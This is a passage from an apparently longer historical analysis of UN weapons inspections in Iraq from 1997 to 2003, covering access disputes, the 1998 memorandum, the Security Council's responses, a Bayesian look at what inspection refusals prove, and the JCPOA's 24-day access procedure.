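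Richard Butler, who had replaced Ekeus that July, protested to Aziz. On 17 September Aziz answered that the incidents were small and unintended, and that he had ordered his officials to follow the rules. The same day the team reached a site in central Baghdad and waited 50 minutes for a senior Iraqi representative. According to UNSCOM's October report, inspectors outside the site saw and filmed Iraqis moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a nearby river.

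UNSCOM concluded that this had invalidated the inspection. The film proved that Iraq had broken the freeze, but nobody could tell whether the papers concerned weapons or were the ordinary secrets of a security service. The rules had given Iraq a legitimate reason to keep inspectors waiting, and UNSCOM had no way to enforce the freeze that was supposed to make the wait harmless.

Ten days later Iraq went further. On 27 and 29 September and 1 October, its officials stopped teams on their way to three sites, which they called "presidential/residential" and declared out of bounds. The chief inspector offered to follow the sensitive-site rules, but Iraq still refused access. Butler wrote to Aziz that UNSCOM could not accept a class of "sensitive-sensitive" sites.

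These refusals were a small share of UNSCOM's work. In the six months to October 1997, visiting teams made more than 170 site inspections and resident monitors made more than 700, and Butler acknowledged that Iraq had not hindered most of them. But he argued that some sites mattered more than others, and that UNSCOM had to see those.

### Five kinds of site

The quarrel over American inspectors interrupted UNSCOM's work for about three weeks in November. In mid-December Butler went to Baghdad to find out which sites Iraq had closed to inspectors. He reported the talks in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997). Aziz divided sites in Iraq into five categories, and only the first came with the access Iraq had accepted in 1991.

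| Category | Examples | Iraq's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Factories, military warehouses and camps | No restrictions |
| National security | Republican Guard and intelligence sites | The 1996 rules, but no entry to the most secret rooms |
| Presidential and sovereign | Places where the president lived or worked; ministry headquarters | No inspection and no overflight under any circumstances |
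| Civilian | Private homes | Entry only with the owner's permission, which Iraq was reluctant to request |
| Foreign | Embassies, foreign companies | UNSCOM had to approach the owners itself |

Butler asked whether special arrangements might make inspections of the presidential sites acceptable. Aziz said none could. Butler then asked for a list or a map, so that the Council could at least see how much of the country Iraq wanted to exempt. Aziz said a map would help the United States bomb the sites, and that he would supply one only if the Council's president guaranteed in writing that this would never happen.

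The two men made progress on sensitive sites. Aziz agreed that more than four inspectors could enter, with the number depending on the size of the site, and that Iraq would shorten the delays at gates and checkpoints. He also agreed that the chief inspector could go in with an Iraqi escort as soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, to make sure nobody moved or burned anything during the wait. This directly addressed what had happened on 17 September.

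Iraq broke the new terms at an inspection on 22 December, but in January Butler reported shorter waits and larger teams. His remaining complaints appear in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998). Iraqi staff had questioned chief inspectors about their colleagues' nationality and expertise, and some had gone in ahead of the inspectors, possibly to clear the buildings. Aziz attributed the questions to curiosity after seven years of inspections. He said that when Iraq meant to block an inspection, it did so politically and bore the consequences.

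At the same talks, Aziz finally said that there were eight presidential sites, in four provinces. Each was a walled compound with many buildings. The ministries' headquarters were closed to inspectors as well. He asked whether UNSCOM really believed that Iraq would hide anthrax or VX in the president's residences, and suggested that even if it had, it would have moved them by now, given the uproar. That was a fair point, though an awkward one for Iraq to make. Four months after the first refusals, a search of the compounds could reveal little about what they had held in September.

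Butler suggested that the buildings where the president lived and worked could have their own procedures, while inspectors could enter the warehouses and security posts around them under the sensitive-site rules. Iraq instead proposed that UNSCOM not try to visit any presidential or sovereign site for three months.

### The memorandum of 23 February 1998

The United States and Britain prepared to attack. Diamond and Leklem report in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* that by mid-February the American-led force in the Gulf had 400 combat aircraft, 20 warships and more than 30,000 troops. Washington first presented air strikes as a way to force Iraq to admit the inspectors. As criticism of that idea grew in late January, Washington changed the aim to punishing Iraq by damaging its weapons plants and its ability to threaten its neighbours. Russia and China opposed any use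 of force.

France looked for terms that Iraq could accept. According to the French government's own account, *France and the crisis of the presidential sites in Iraq*, a senior official took proposals to Baghdad on 3 February. After French, Russian and Arab League diplomacy, Iraq accepted access in principle but not the practical arrangements.

Meanwhile a technical mission appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan surveyed the perimeters of the eight sites. This gave the UN the boundaries that Aziz had refused to show Butler, and Annan attached the survey to a letter to Aziz on 21 February. Annan had gone to Baghdad with the Council's unanimous support. He met Saddam Hussein and signed a memorandum of understanding with Aziz on 23 February.

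In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the United Nations and the Republic of Iraq* (1998), published in full by the Associated Press, Iraq again promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access. UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about national security, sovereignty and dignity, a longer list than the "security concerns" of 1996. At the eight presidential sites, a Special Group of diplomats and inspectors would follow special procedures for "initial and subsequent entries". Existing procedures would apply everywhere else, so ministry headquarters were open to inspection, contrary to Aziz's claim. Annan also promised to bring the lifting of sanctions to the Security Council's full attention.

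### Who decided on an entry

*Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) set out the procedures. The head of UNSCOM or of the IAEA decided whether inspectors needed to enter a presidential site and chose the date and time. He informed the Commissioner, whom Annan had chosen to lead the Special Group. The Commissioner then notified Iraq, but only at the moment the inspecting body had chosen. The notice had to state how many people were coming and how many of them were diplomats. The procedures set no minimum warning period, so on paper UNSCOM could still arrive almost unannounced.

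At least two senior diplomats had to accompany every team to observe whether both sides were carrying out the memorandum in good faith. They could report to the Commissioner, who could take a matter to Annan, but they could not stop an inspection. UNSCOM or the IAEA named each team's leader, who could divide the team into smaller groups.

The rules gave Iraq observers and let its representative comment on or object to entry into a particular building, but Iraq had no veto. The team had to "take into consideration" what he said and then decide for itself what to do, and his comments could not impede its work. Inspectors also kept all their rights under the letters of May 1991.

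UNSCOM first tested the memorandum at ordinary and sensitive sites. From 5 to 12 March it sent back a team that Iraq had blocked in January over the nationality of its members. *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'* (Leklem 1998) notes that the team entered every site it named, including the Ministry of Defence, which UNSCOM had never visited before. UNSCOM reported that Iraq had fully respected the revised rules for sensitive sites. It is hard to tell whether Iraq cooperated because of the better rules, since the American strike force was still in the Gulf.

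### A thousand buildings, mostly empty

The Special Group visited the eight presidential sites between 26 March and 2 April. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who headed the UN's disarmament department, led the group as Commissioner and brought 20 senior diplomats. Charles Duelfer, Butler's American deputy, led the inspectors. He put their number at about 71, from 17 countries, while Leklem counted 88 UNSCOM personnel. Both leaders wrote reports, and Annan (1998) sent them to the Council with his *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*.

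The inspectors made brief visits to about 1,000 buildings. Each inspector often had five or more Iraqi escorts, which slowed the work so much that inspectors sometimes asked the escorts to wait outside. About 25 UN vehicles travelled with 40 to 50 or more Iraqi ones, in convoys that were sometimes over a kilometre long. Senior Iraqis, including Aziz, came along and could settle problems quickly. When nobody could find a key, Iraqi officials were often ready to break down the door, even a steel one.

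Outside Baghdad, the inspectors found no documents or computers. In the capital they found a few at selected government offices, but most buildings were empty, and Iraq had also cleared the part of the Republican Palace that it described as the president's. Iraq said it had emptied the buildings because it expected air strikes. This is believable, since hundreds of combat aircraft were in the region, but an evacuation for that reason would also have removed any incriminating papers.

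Duelfer called the visits a baseline survey. The inspectors recorded each building's location and purpose so that later inspections without notice could be better focused, and they corrected the boundaries of four sites. Duelfer stressed that he had not come to search for weapons and that Iraq had had over a month to prepare. Counting from the first refusal in September, Iraq had 180 days.

### Over the inspectors' heads

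Aerial photography caused the most serious dispute. UNSCOM wanted its helicopter to photograph each site as a whole, to check what the teams on the ground reported about the buildings. Iraq objected on national security grounds, a real concern for a country that expected to be bombed. Duelfer would not continue the inspection without the flights. Iraqi officials bypassed his team and took the matter to Annan's representatives, then to Annan himself. Annan supported UNSCOM, and Iraq gave way.

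Duelfer got his photographs but disliked how he got them. He wrote that the episode might mark a fundamental change in relations between Iraq and UNSCOM. If Iraq could appeal a chief inspector's decisions to the Secretary-General's representative, the inspector's authority would depend on the representative's support, which he might not have in the next dispute.

Iraqi officials objected again at the Republican Palace, saying that flights over populated areas were new and that pictures from UNSCOM's U-2 aircraft should be enough. They allowed a 45-minute flight on 2 April, on condition that nobody cite it as a precedent. The two sides also improvised compromises over satellite positioning equipment and sketches of buildings. Iraq let the helicopter land inside a presidential site only once. At Basrah it refused a landing inside the site on grounds of national dignity, so Dhanapala landed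 just outside and continued by car.

### The diplomat's report and the inspector's

Dhanapala's account of the photography dispute is much calmer. He wrote that negotiations on the spot had led Iraq to allow photography for a reasonable amount of time, without setting a rule, and he did not mention the appeal to Annan. He found relations between inspectors and Iraqis correct and restrained, and he credited the diplomats with clearing up several misunderstandings.

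Duelfer also called Iraq's cooperation satisfactory and thought the diplomats had generally worked out well. But he reported that some had argued with inspectors and taken Iraq's side. He thought Iraq sometimes raised spurious complaints with the diplomats to put his team on the defensive.

Duelfer was more worried by Iraq's insistence that no inspector enter a building without a diplomat. The procedures required two diplomats for a whole team. Because 20 were available, Duelfer complied, but he did not accept the demand for future inspections. In a surprise inspection, several groups have to move at once. If each needed a diplomat, UNSCOM might first have to bring in enough senior diplomats from abroad, which would alert Iraq. Dhanapala treated the few occasions when a group had no diplomat as lapses to correct.

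Dhanapala also did not mention that Iraq had emptied the buildings, which Duelfer considered a reason to go back. Dhanapala and the other diplomats were there to observe whether the parties were keeping their agreement, and by that standard the visits went well. But eight days of escorted tours had not tested whether inspectors could ever find anything in these places, which Duelfer had to consider.

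### "Initial and subsequent entries"

UNSCOM and Iraq disagreed about how long access would last. After agreeing new boundaries, UNSCOM wanted 24 hours' notice before Iraq changed them again. General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, asked Duelfer to leave this out of the note they were signing, because it would imply a continuing right of access. He said Iraq had agreed only to a series of visits over a limited period. Duelfer answered that long-term monitoring would require access too, and that he understood Annan to share this view. They dropped the clause without resolving the disagreement.

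The wording favours UNSCOM's claim to a continuing right of access. The memorandum provides for "initial and subsequent entries" to perform the mandated tasks, and it sets no end date. Annan's procedures of 9 March define those tasks to include the monitoring plans that the Council approved in 1991, which have no end date either. Iraq could reply that Annan had drawn up the procedures himself and that Aziz had signed only the memorandum, which doesn't specify how many "subsequent" entries are allowed. This vagueness probably helped both men to sign in February. In April UNSCOM announced that it would exercise a continuing right of access, although Iraq had already said that no such right existed.

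### Was the compromise worth it?

The French government argued that war would have been out of proportion to a dispute over eight sites while inspections continued everywhere else. It also argued that bombing could not have destroyed weapons whose location nobody knew, and would certainly have ended Iraq's cooperation in disarmament. France credited the combination of constant negotiation and military pressure, rather than diplomacy alone. Butler also approved of the arrangement, which according to Diamond and Leklem he had proposed in January.

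A day after the signing, Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute made the opposing case in *Assessing the UN-Iraq Accord* (Eisenstadt, 1998). He argued that Iraq would learn that obstruction works, since it had blocked inspectors for months and received a negotiation with the Secretary-General, new rules and a promise to respect its dignity. The promise closely resembled the one of June 1996, which in his view had helped bring about this crisis. He also expected the diplomats to bring the Council's quarrels into the inspections. Because Annan had staked his reputation on the deal, Eisenstadt thought he would be reluctant to declare that Iraq had broken it.

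The visits confirmed some of Eisenstadt's concerns. He had asked whether every inspector would need a diplomat before entering a room, and Iraq made a similar demand for every building. Some diplomats took sides. However, Annan backed the inspectors in the dispute over photographs, when he could have kept the week calm by giving in. This is some evidence against Eisenstadt's fear, but it did not test whether Annan would publicly accuse Iraq of a violation.

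Inspectors had entered sites that Iraq had said were closed under any circumstances, and had used most of their normal methods there. But Iraq attached a reservation to nearly every concession, so the precedent was weaker than it first appeared. UNSCOM could expect to argue again about the helicopter, the diplomats and the right to return.

Iraq had also gained time. UNSCOM reported in April that it had made virtually no progress in verifying disarmament during the four-month crisis, and that if Iraq had intended this, it had largely succeeded. Air strikes would not have recovered those months or the contents of the buildings, so the compromise was probably still the better choice in February. But its value for disarmament depended on the surprise inspections that the survey was meant to prepare for, and Iraq began to withdraw its cooperation in August 1998.

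## How refusals in Iraq led to force, and what they proved

Between June 1996 and November 1998, the Security Council adopted seven resolutions about inspectors' access in Iraq. Over the same period, Iraq went from blocking inspectors at individual sites to refusing all disarmament work, and finally all inspection. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and UN inspectors did not work there again for almost four years.

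### What each response obtained

One of the Council's mildest responses was among its most effective. On 8 March 1996, while an inspection team waited outside the Ministry of Irrigation, the Council's president called in Iraq's ambassador and briefed the press. The members agreed to meet again the next morning if the team was still outside, but Iraq let the team in before then. In a letter reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, Ekeus called the Council's prompt and unanimous action decisive. He had also spent the night negotiating terms with Aziz by telephone, so the Council probably deserves only part of the credit.

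The formal resolutions that followed had less effect.

| Resolution | What the Council did | For–against–abstaining | What Iraq did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1060, 12 June 1996 | Deplored the refusals and demanded access | 15–0–0 | Turned inspectors away the next day, then negotiated the sensitive-site rules |
| 1115, 21 June 1997 | Postponed its reviews of sanctions; threatened measures against officials | 15–0–0 | Refused access to more sites in September |
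| 1134, 23 October 1997 | Threatened a travel ban; postponed the reviews again | 10–0–5 | Demanded six days later that UNSCOM's Americans stay out |
| 1137, 12 November 1997 | Imposed the travel ban | 15–0–0 | Expelled the American inspectors, then let them return later that month |
| 1154, 2 March 1998 | Endorsed Annan's memorandum; warned of "severest consequences" for violations | 15–0–0 | Opened the presidential sites and cooperated more until the summer |
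| 1194, 9 September 1998 | Suspended all sanctions reviews; offered a comprehensive review if Iraq resumed cooperation | 15–0–0 | Stopped monitoring as well on 31 October |
| 1205, 5 November 1998 | Condemned the halt as a flagrant violation | 15–0–0 | Reversed its decision on 14 November, as American forces built up in the Gulf |

Four of these resolutions dealt with the sanctions reviews, at which the Council regularly considered whether to ease the embargo. Postponing the reviews was a weak punishment, since Iraq doubted that they would bring relief anyway. It also removed the Council's opportunities to reward better behaviour.

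The dispute over American inspectors disrupted both inspections and monitoring. According to a UN press release (1997), Iraq announced on 29 October that it would cooperate only if no Americans took part, and the next day it barred three American officials at an airfield. From 3 to 7 November it turned inspectors away from sites because of their nationality. It also warned UNSCOM not to send its U-2 aircraft. Meanwhile, Iraq moved equipment that UNSCOM was monitoring, and someone apparently covered or tampered with the cameras. Iraq said it was protecting the equipment from an American attack and would return it. This explanation was plausible, but UNSCOM could no longer tell what the equipment was being used for.

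The travel ban covered officials and officers responsible for the obstruction, but exempted people on genuine diplomatic assignments. IPS's *Security Council to Move on Travel Ban* (1997) predicted that it would look mild after a two-week standoff, although American diplomats valued it as proof that the Council was united again. That unity was limited, since Egypt voted for the ban but said that nothing in the resolution could lead to the use of force. RFE/RL (1997) reported that Iraq refused to comply on the day of the vote. Iraq soon expelled the American inspectors, who returned after Russian mediation.

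The ban's one advantage over the oil embargo was that Iraq could end it quickly by giving UNSCOM full access. It would lapse one day after Butler reported that Iraq was doing so. In May 1998 he reported that access to sites and equipment was good enough, and the ban ended, although Iraq was still withholding records.

### From the August halt to the air strikes

The last attempt to finish UNSCOM's work by agreement began in June 1998, when Butler and Aziz settled on a six-week schedule. The UN's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) records progress on missiles. Inspectors could now account for at least 43 of the 45 chemical and biological warheads that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. But Iraq did not supply the documents UNSCOM had requested. In July a chief inspector found a paper at Iraqi Air Force headquarters that listed the chemical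 munitions Iraq had used in the 1980s. Its figures differed from Iraq's declarations, and an Iraqi official took the paper away.

In early August Butler proposed four more weeks of intensive work. Aziz demanded that Butler immediately report that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Butler said he lacked the evidence, and Aziz called further discussion useless. On 5 August Iraq stopped all disarmament inspections. It said monitoring could continue, but in September it blocked a monitoring team from an undeclared site because it regarded such visits as disarmament work.

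On 31 October Iraq stopped the monitoring too. Butler moved his staff to Bahrain on 11 November for their safety, and Annan appealed twice to Saddam Hussein. On 14 November Aziz wrote that Iraq would resume cooperation. The prospect of an attack probably influenced Iraq more than the two resolutions of that autumn. But Aziz cited Annan's letter and assurances from Council members about the comprehensive review, which gave Iraq a way to back down.

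The inspectors went back on 17 November, and the next four weeks tested Iraq's promise. In his report of 15 December, published as *The Iraq Crisis* (Butler, 1998), Butler acknowledged that Iraq had cooperated with most monitoring inspections. Iraq was less cooperative when asked for evidence. UNSCOM requested 12 sets of documents on chemical weapons and missiles and received one, of 64 pages, which did not seem to contain what it wanted. Iraq said the other documents did not exist, could not be found or were irrelevant. It offered only to "consider" relevant parts of the Air Force paper with UNSCOM's experts, in the presence of Annan's representative.

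An UNSCOM team also visited six places in search of hidden weapons material:

- Iraq declared a military site and an office of the Special Security Organization sensitive, but raised no objection to the inspections.
- At a headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party, where UNSCOM said it had solid evidence of banned material, the two sides could not agree on terms of entry. Iraq asked for a formal letter stating what the inspectors were looking for, which would have told it what to remove.
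- Iraq had emptied the former headquarters of the Special Security Organization and would not say where the contents were.
- Two inspectors walked briefly through a private house with the residents' permission.
- Iraq had prepared the offices of its arms industry for the visit, and the team judged that it had expected them.

Butler cancelled the rest of the planned visits and reported that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it had promised.

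Others judged the same four weeks differently. The Iraq Inquiry recounts that the IAEA reported that Iraq had provided the necessary level of cooperation on its nuclear work, and that Annan said UNSCOM's report presented a mixed picture. Aziz complained that a large team had come without the agreed notice and behaved provocatively. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Annan suggested three options to the Council: decide that there was no basis yet for a comprehensive review, give Iraq more time to show full cooperation, or hold the review anyway to establish what inspectors had achieved since 1991.

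Butler withdrew his staff on 16 December, and American and British air strikes began that day, before the Council had decided whether Iraq's conduct justified an attack. Butler's finding that Iraq had not cooperated fully was fair, but one disputed entry and several emptied buildings did not show that Iraq had banned weapons.

The strikes lasted until 19 December. IPS's *Council Rift on Iraq Is Hard to Heal* (1999) reported that American officials estimated the strikes had set Iraq's weapons programmes back by at least a year. The strikes also ended what remained of the inspections, which were the UN's best means of detecting banned weapons work. Iraq now refused even to discuss monitors until the Council lifted sanctions. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate that later replaced UNSCOM, says Iraq engaged in banned missile work from 1999 to 2002, when no inspectors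 were present.

### Why the pressure weakened

France, Russia and China increasingly wanted to end sanctions and replace disarmament inspections with monitoring. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq fully disarmed first. The split became visible in October 1997, when France, Russia, China, Egypt and Kenya abstained on resolution 1134. Six days later, Iraq demanded the removal of the Americans. It may have expected the divided Council to accept this, but the demand reunited the Council for a time.

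Later evidence shows that Iraq worked to divide the Council. After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for banned weapons. The Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) and its companion chapters describe an Iraqi campaign to win over Russia, France and China through diplomacy and economic favours. Iraq also allocated rights to buy its oil in ways meant to influence UN members. Those governments may also have sincerely objected to the sanctions, which had caused great hardship among ordinary Iraqis.

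Iraq also saw little to gain by complying, and had reason to suspect that no disclosure would be enough. Saddam at first expected the sanctions to be brief. According to the Group, he gave up that hope by 1998, when the Council had not lifted them even though he believed Iraq had done what it asked. Butler told Aziz in June 1998 that full cooperation should make it possible to settle every remaining question. But even if Iraq settled them, the United States could have vetoed an end to the oil embargo, and by January 1999, IPS reported, Washington was more committed than ever to overthrowing Saddam.

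Defiance also became less damaging to Iraq. From late 1996 Iraq could sell oil under a UN programme to pay for food, medicine and other civilian needs. *Regime Strategic Intent* credits the programme with rescuing the economy from terminal decline, and Iraq soon learned to draw illicit income from it. The programme met a humanitarian need that the Council could hardly ignore, but it weakened the embargo's pressure on Iraq.

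A year after the strikes, the Council tried to give Iraq more reason to cooperate. Resolution 1284 of December 1999 replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and offered to suspend sanctions rather than end them. If the inspectors reported 120 days of cooperation, the Council intended to suspend the trade bans for renewable periods of 120 days. The bans would return on the fifth working day after a report that Iraq had stopped cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise. Any permanent member could veto such a decision, so Iraq's supporters on the Council could not have blocked the return of sanctions on their own. The JCPOA's snapback later reversed the veto in a similar way. But France, Russia, China and Malaysia abstained on resolution 1284, and Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC for almost three years.

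### The espionage affair

Iraq had long called UNSCOM a cover for American spying, and in January 1999 press reports supported the accusation. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes reports in *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe*, based on sources in Annan's office, that the United States had used UNSCOM's search for hidden weapons to gather information on Saddam's security services, and that this had helped it attack the regime the previous December.

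The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. According to the *Post*, it gave Butler and Duelfer the parts of the messages relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. In February Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992.

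How much UNSCOM knew is disputed. Citing a leak from UN officials, IPS reported that UNSCOM had shared secret information about Iraq's leaders, including Saddam's whereabouts, with American intelligence, and that Butler knew. Arms Control Today considered the extent of UNSCOM's knowledge unclear.

UNSCOM's defenders pointed out that UN resolutions explicitly called for governments to assist it with intelligence, and that it could not have uncovered an organised deception by relying on what Iraq chose to show. American officials added that Iraq itself had given the job of hiding weapons to the services that protected the president, so anyone listening for evidence of concealment would inevitably hear about his security too.

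This is a good defence of the interception, but it does little to justify using the leftover material to choose bombing targets, if the newspapers were right that this happened. Their reports made Aziz's fear that a map of the presidential sites would help American bombers look much more reasonable, whatever else Iraq had wanted to protect.

Butler announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term. In March a panel of experts under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim proposed a stricter rule in its report to the Council (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). Intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, apart from the dialogue needed to clarify it. UNMOVIC also hired its inspectors on UN contracts instead of borrowing them from governments. These changes could reduce a government's influence over inspectors, though an inspector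 could still pass on what he saw.

### Open doors, and no stockpiles

In November 2002 the Council passed resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, and inspectors returned that month. UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out more than 350 inspections in the first two months, according to *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003). Unlike in the 1990s, Iraq gave prompt access throughout, including to Saddam's palaces, and the inspectors found no banned weapons.

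Inspectors now had access, but the 12,000-page declaration Iraq submitted in December did not resolve the discrepancies over VX, anthrax and bacterial growth medium that had remained in 1998. Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC, called it "practically devoid of new evidence". Iraq's list of weapons staff also omitted people inspectors already knew about, and in January Iraq promised to supply more names. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded.

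The Iraq Survey Group then had control of the country and custody of its former leaders, which no earlier inspectors had had. It concluded that Iraq's capability in weapons of mass destruction was "essentially destroyed in 1991", and it found no evidence that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles after that year. The destruction in 1991 was not complete, because Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995, and UNSCOM then destroyed the programme's main plant. Still, when Iraq turned inspectors away in 1997 and 1998, it was not protecting the large stockpiles that many governments feared.

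*Regime Strategic Intent* attributes Iraq's behaviour to Saddam's conflicting aims. He wanted sanctions lifted, which required some cooperation. He also wanted to preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild the weapons later, keep foreigners away from his security system and avoid losing face. Iran was his main worry. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s war, and that his arsenal had deterred the American-led coalition from going further in 1991. In remarks that the Acronym Institute reproduces, Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, said Saddam had explained that he was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran.

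This account depends heavily on interviews with prisoners. *Regime Strategic Intent* acknowledges that many feared prosecution, avoided sensitive subjects or blamed people who were dead or had fled. Its analysts compared the testimony with captured documents, but Saddam had no written plan for reviving the weapons. The evidence for his motives is therefore weaker than the evidence that the stockpiles were gone. A defeated leader might also rather say he had fooled Iran than admit he had misjudged the United States. Even so, the explanation fits his conduct, because he could hardly convince the Council that he was disarmed while leaving Iran in doubt.

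### What a refusal proves

Iraq's refusals were a sign of something, but observers who took them as proof of stockpiles were wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, helps to explain the mistake. Call a state guilty if it is hiding banned weapons and innocent if it is not. Then:

P(guilty, given a refusal) = P(refusal if guilty) × P(guilty) ÷ [P(refusal if guilty) × P(guilty) + P(refusal if innocent) × P(innocent)]

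Take some invented numbers. An analyst begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that a state is guilty. She believes that 90% of guilty states would refuse an inspection, and that 60% of innocent ones would too, to protect military secrets or their leaders. The calculation is:

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%

The refusal raises her estimate only from 50% to 60%. It would rise much more if innocent states rarely refused. The table varies how often they refuse while keeping the other two invented numbers fixed. It also shows what her estimate should be if the state lets the inspectors in.

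| Innocent states that refuse (invented) | Chance of guilt after a refusal | Chance of guilt after entry |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% | 9% |

In the first row, letting inspectors in is much stronger evidence than keeping them out. Duelfer reasoned similarly after the war. PBS (2004) reported that he had expected to find more weapons than he did, but he called Iraq's admission of inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. Letting inspectors in is strong evidence only if a guilty state would find entry dangerous. A state that has had months to empty a building can open it safely, so Iraq's tours of the presidential sites in 1998 were much weaker evidence of innocence than prompt entry would have been.

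The share of innocent states that refuse inspectors also depends on the site. An innocent government has much more reason to keep inspectors out of the president's bedroom than out of a fertiliser factory. Iraq mostly opened its factories and resisted at sites connected with Saddam's guards, where it had reason to resist whether or not it was hiding weapons.

If the same security service refuses five times for the same reason, the last four refusals add very little evidence. If the analyst treated all five as independent, she would raise her estimate too far, from 50% to about 88%. Iraq's proven lies were a better reason for suspicion than the number of refusals, because the lies were about the weapons themselves.

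Inspectors can make refusals more informative by removing innocent reasons to refuse. If they offer managed access and keep what they learn away from foreign air forces, fewer innocent states should refuse, and the analyst moves down the table. UNSCOM tried part of this with the sensitive-site rules, and suspicion reasonably increased when Iraq rejected even those in the autumn of 1997. But the rules did not address the fear that inspectors' information would help someone kill Saddam, and the espionage affair later showed that this fear had some basis.

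The labels "guilty" and "innocent" are also too crude for Iraq, which had no large stockpiles but was still hiding documents, past deceptions and a wish to rearm. A refusal can be good evidence that a government is hiding something but provide little evidence of what it is hiding.

### Who had to prove what

Iraq argued in 1998 that it had disarmed and that UNSCOM should prove otherwise or close the file. UNSCOM answered that the Council had given Iraq the duty of disclosure, because only Iraq knew what it had made and what had become of it. In its October 1998 report, UNSCOM asked whether Iraq would be expected to verify the full account if UNSCOM had to write it.

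Resolution 687 clearly supported UNSCOM on this point, and UNSCOM had good reasons not to accept Iraq's word. In July 1998 international experts again found that they could not verify Iraq's biological declaration. A week later a senior Iraqi official announced that Iraq had filled sixteen missile warheads with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin, reversing the numbers it had previously declared. He offered no documents, and the change contradicted three years of testimony from the people involved.

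Chemical evidence raised similar doubts. An American laboratory found traces of degraded VX on fragments of destroyed warheads, although Iraq denied ever putting VX into a weapon. International experts accepted the results as valid. In November Iraq claimed for the first time that someone had deliberately tampered with the samples.

Iraq's position did have some practical merit. If it really had kept no records of its secret destruction of weapons, it could not produce the proof UNSCOM wanted, however willing it became. UNMOVIC later said that proving a negative was in many cases "a mission impossible" and would lead to unending inspections. Iraq had created much of this problem itself, but that did not make the missing evidence recoverable.

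The remaining gaps also varied in importance. Amorim's panel noted that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles and supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, and it judged that most of the banned programmes were gone. But Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and nobody could establish where they were. In a dozen other shells that inspectors recovered, the agent was still at least 94% pure after seven years, so the missing shells could still have been usable weapons.

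UNSCOM conceded in October 1998 that it might never verify everything. The panel accepted that some uncertainty was inevitable and left the Council to decide how much it could tolerate. It proposed to continue the search for answers within a stronger monitoring system, with full rights of access. The more questions Iraq resolved, the less intrusive the monitoring would need to be.

This divided the burden sensibly. Iraq would still have to explain itself and hand over the records it had, but inspectors would not need a perfect account of 1991 before the Council could offer any relief. Resolution 1284 adopted much of the idea and required the inspectors to define Iraq's remaining tasks precisely. But monitoring could compensate for missing records only if inspectors were in the country, and by then Iraq had kept them out for a year.

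## The JCPOA's 24-day access procedure, step by step

The rules for inspecting Iraq set no limit on how long a dispute over entry could last, and the UN Security Council had to work out a response each time. The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran tried to set both a time limit and a penalty in advance. Their access procedure is in paragraphs 74 to 78 of Section Q of the deal's first annex. The Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal and reproduced its text.

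### From a suspicion to an entry

The procedure applies to places Iran has not declared. Under paragraph 74, the IAEA must request access in good faith, ask for no more than it needs, and not aim to interfere with Iran's military or other national security activities. This limits the purpose of a request, but nothing in the deal's text exempts military sites. Samore counts them among the places inspectors could ask to see, although Alterman wrote in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* that the deal kept inspectors out of anything Iran considered a military site. Iran could still cite paragraph 74 to claim that a particular request was aimed at its military secrets.

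Under paragraph 75, the IAEA first tells Iran why it is concerned about a location and asks for clarification. If Iran's explanation does not resolve the concern, paragraph 76 lets the IAEA request access, but only to verify that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities and nothing else that would breach the deal. The agency must give its reasons for the request in writing and make relevant information available.

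Iran can respond by proposing another way to settle the question, which paragraph 77 obliges the IAEA to consider promptly. The deadlines are all in paragraph 78:

- Iran and the IAEA have 14 days from the access request to agree on arrangements.
- If they fail, the members of the Joint Commission have seven days to consult and act. Iran and the IAEA can still reach their own agreement during this time. Otherwise the members "advise on the necessary means" to resolve the concern, by consensus or by five votes out of eight.
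- Iran then has three days to carry out those means.

The Commission also takes over if Iran and the IAEA try an alternative that does not settle the question. The paragraph does not make clear how long they may try it.

The word "advise" caused an argument. Fradkin and Libby argued in *Iran Inspections in 24 Days*, a critical Wall Street Journal article, that a right to advise is not a right to determine, so Iran's three days would start only once Iran itself had agreed to something. Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, also thought the wording suggested that the powers would not decide for themselves what Iran had to do.

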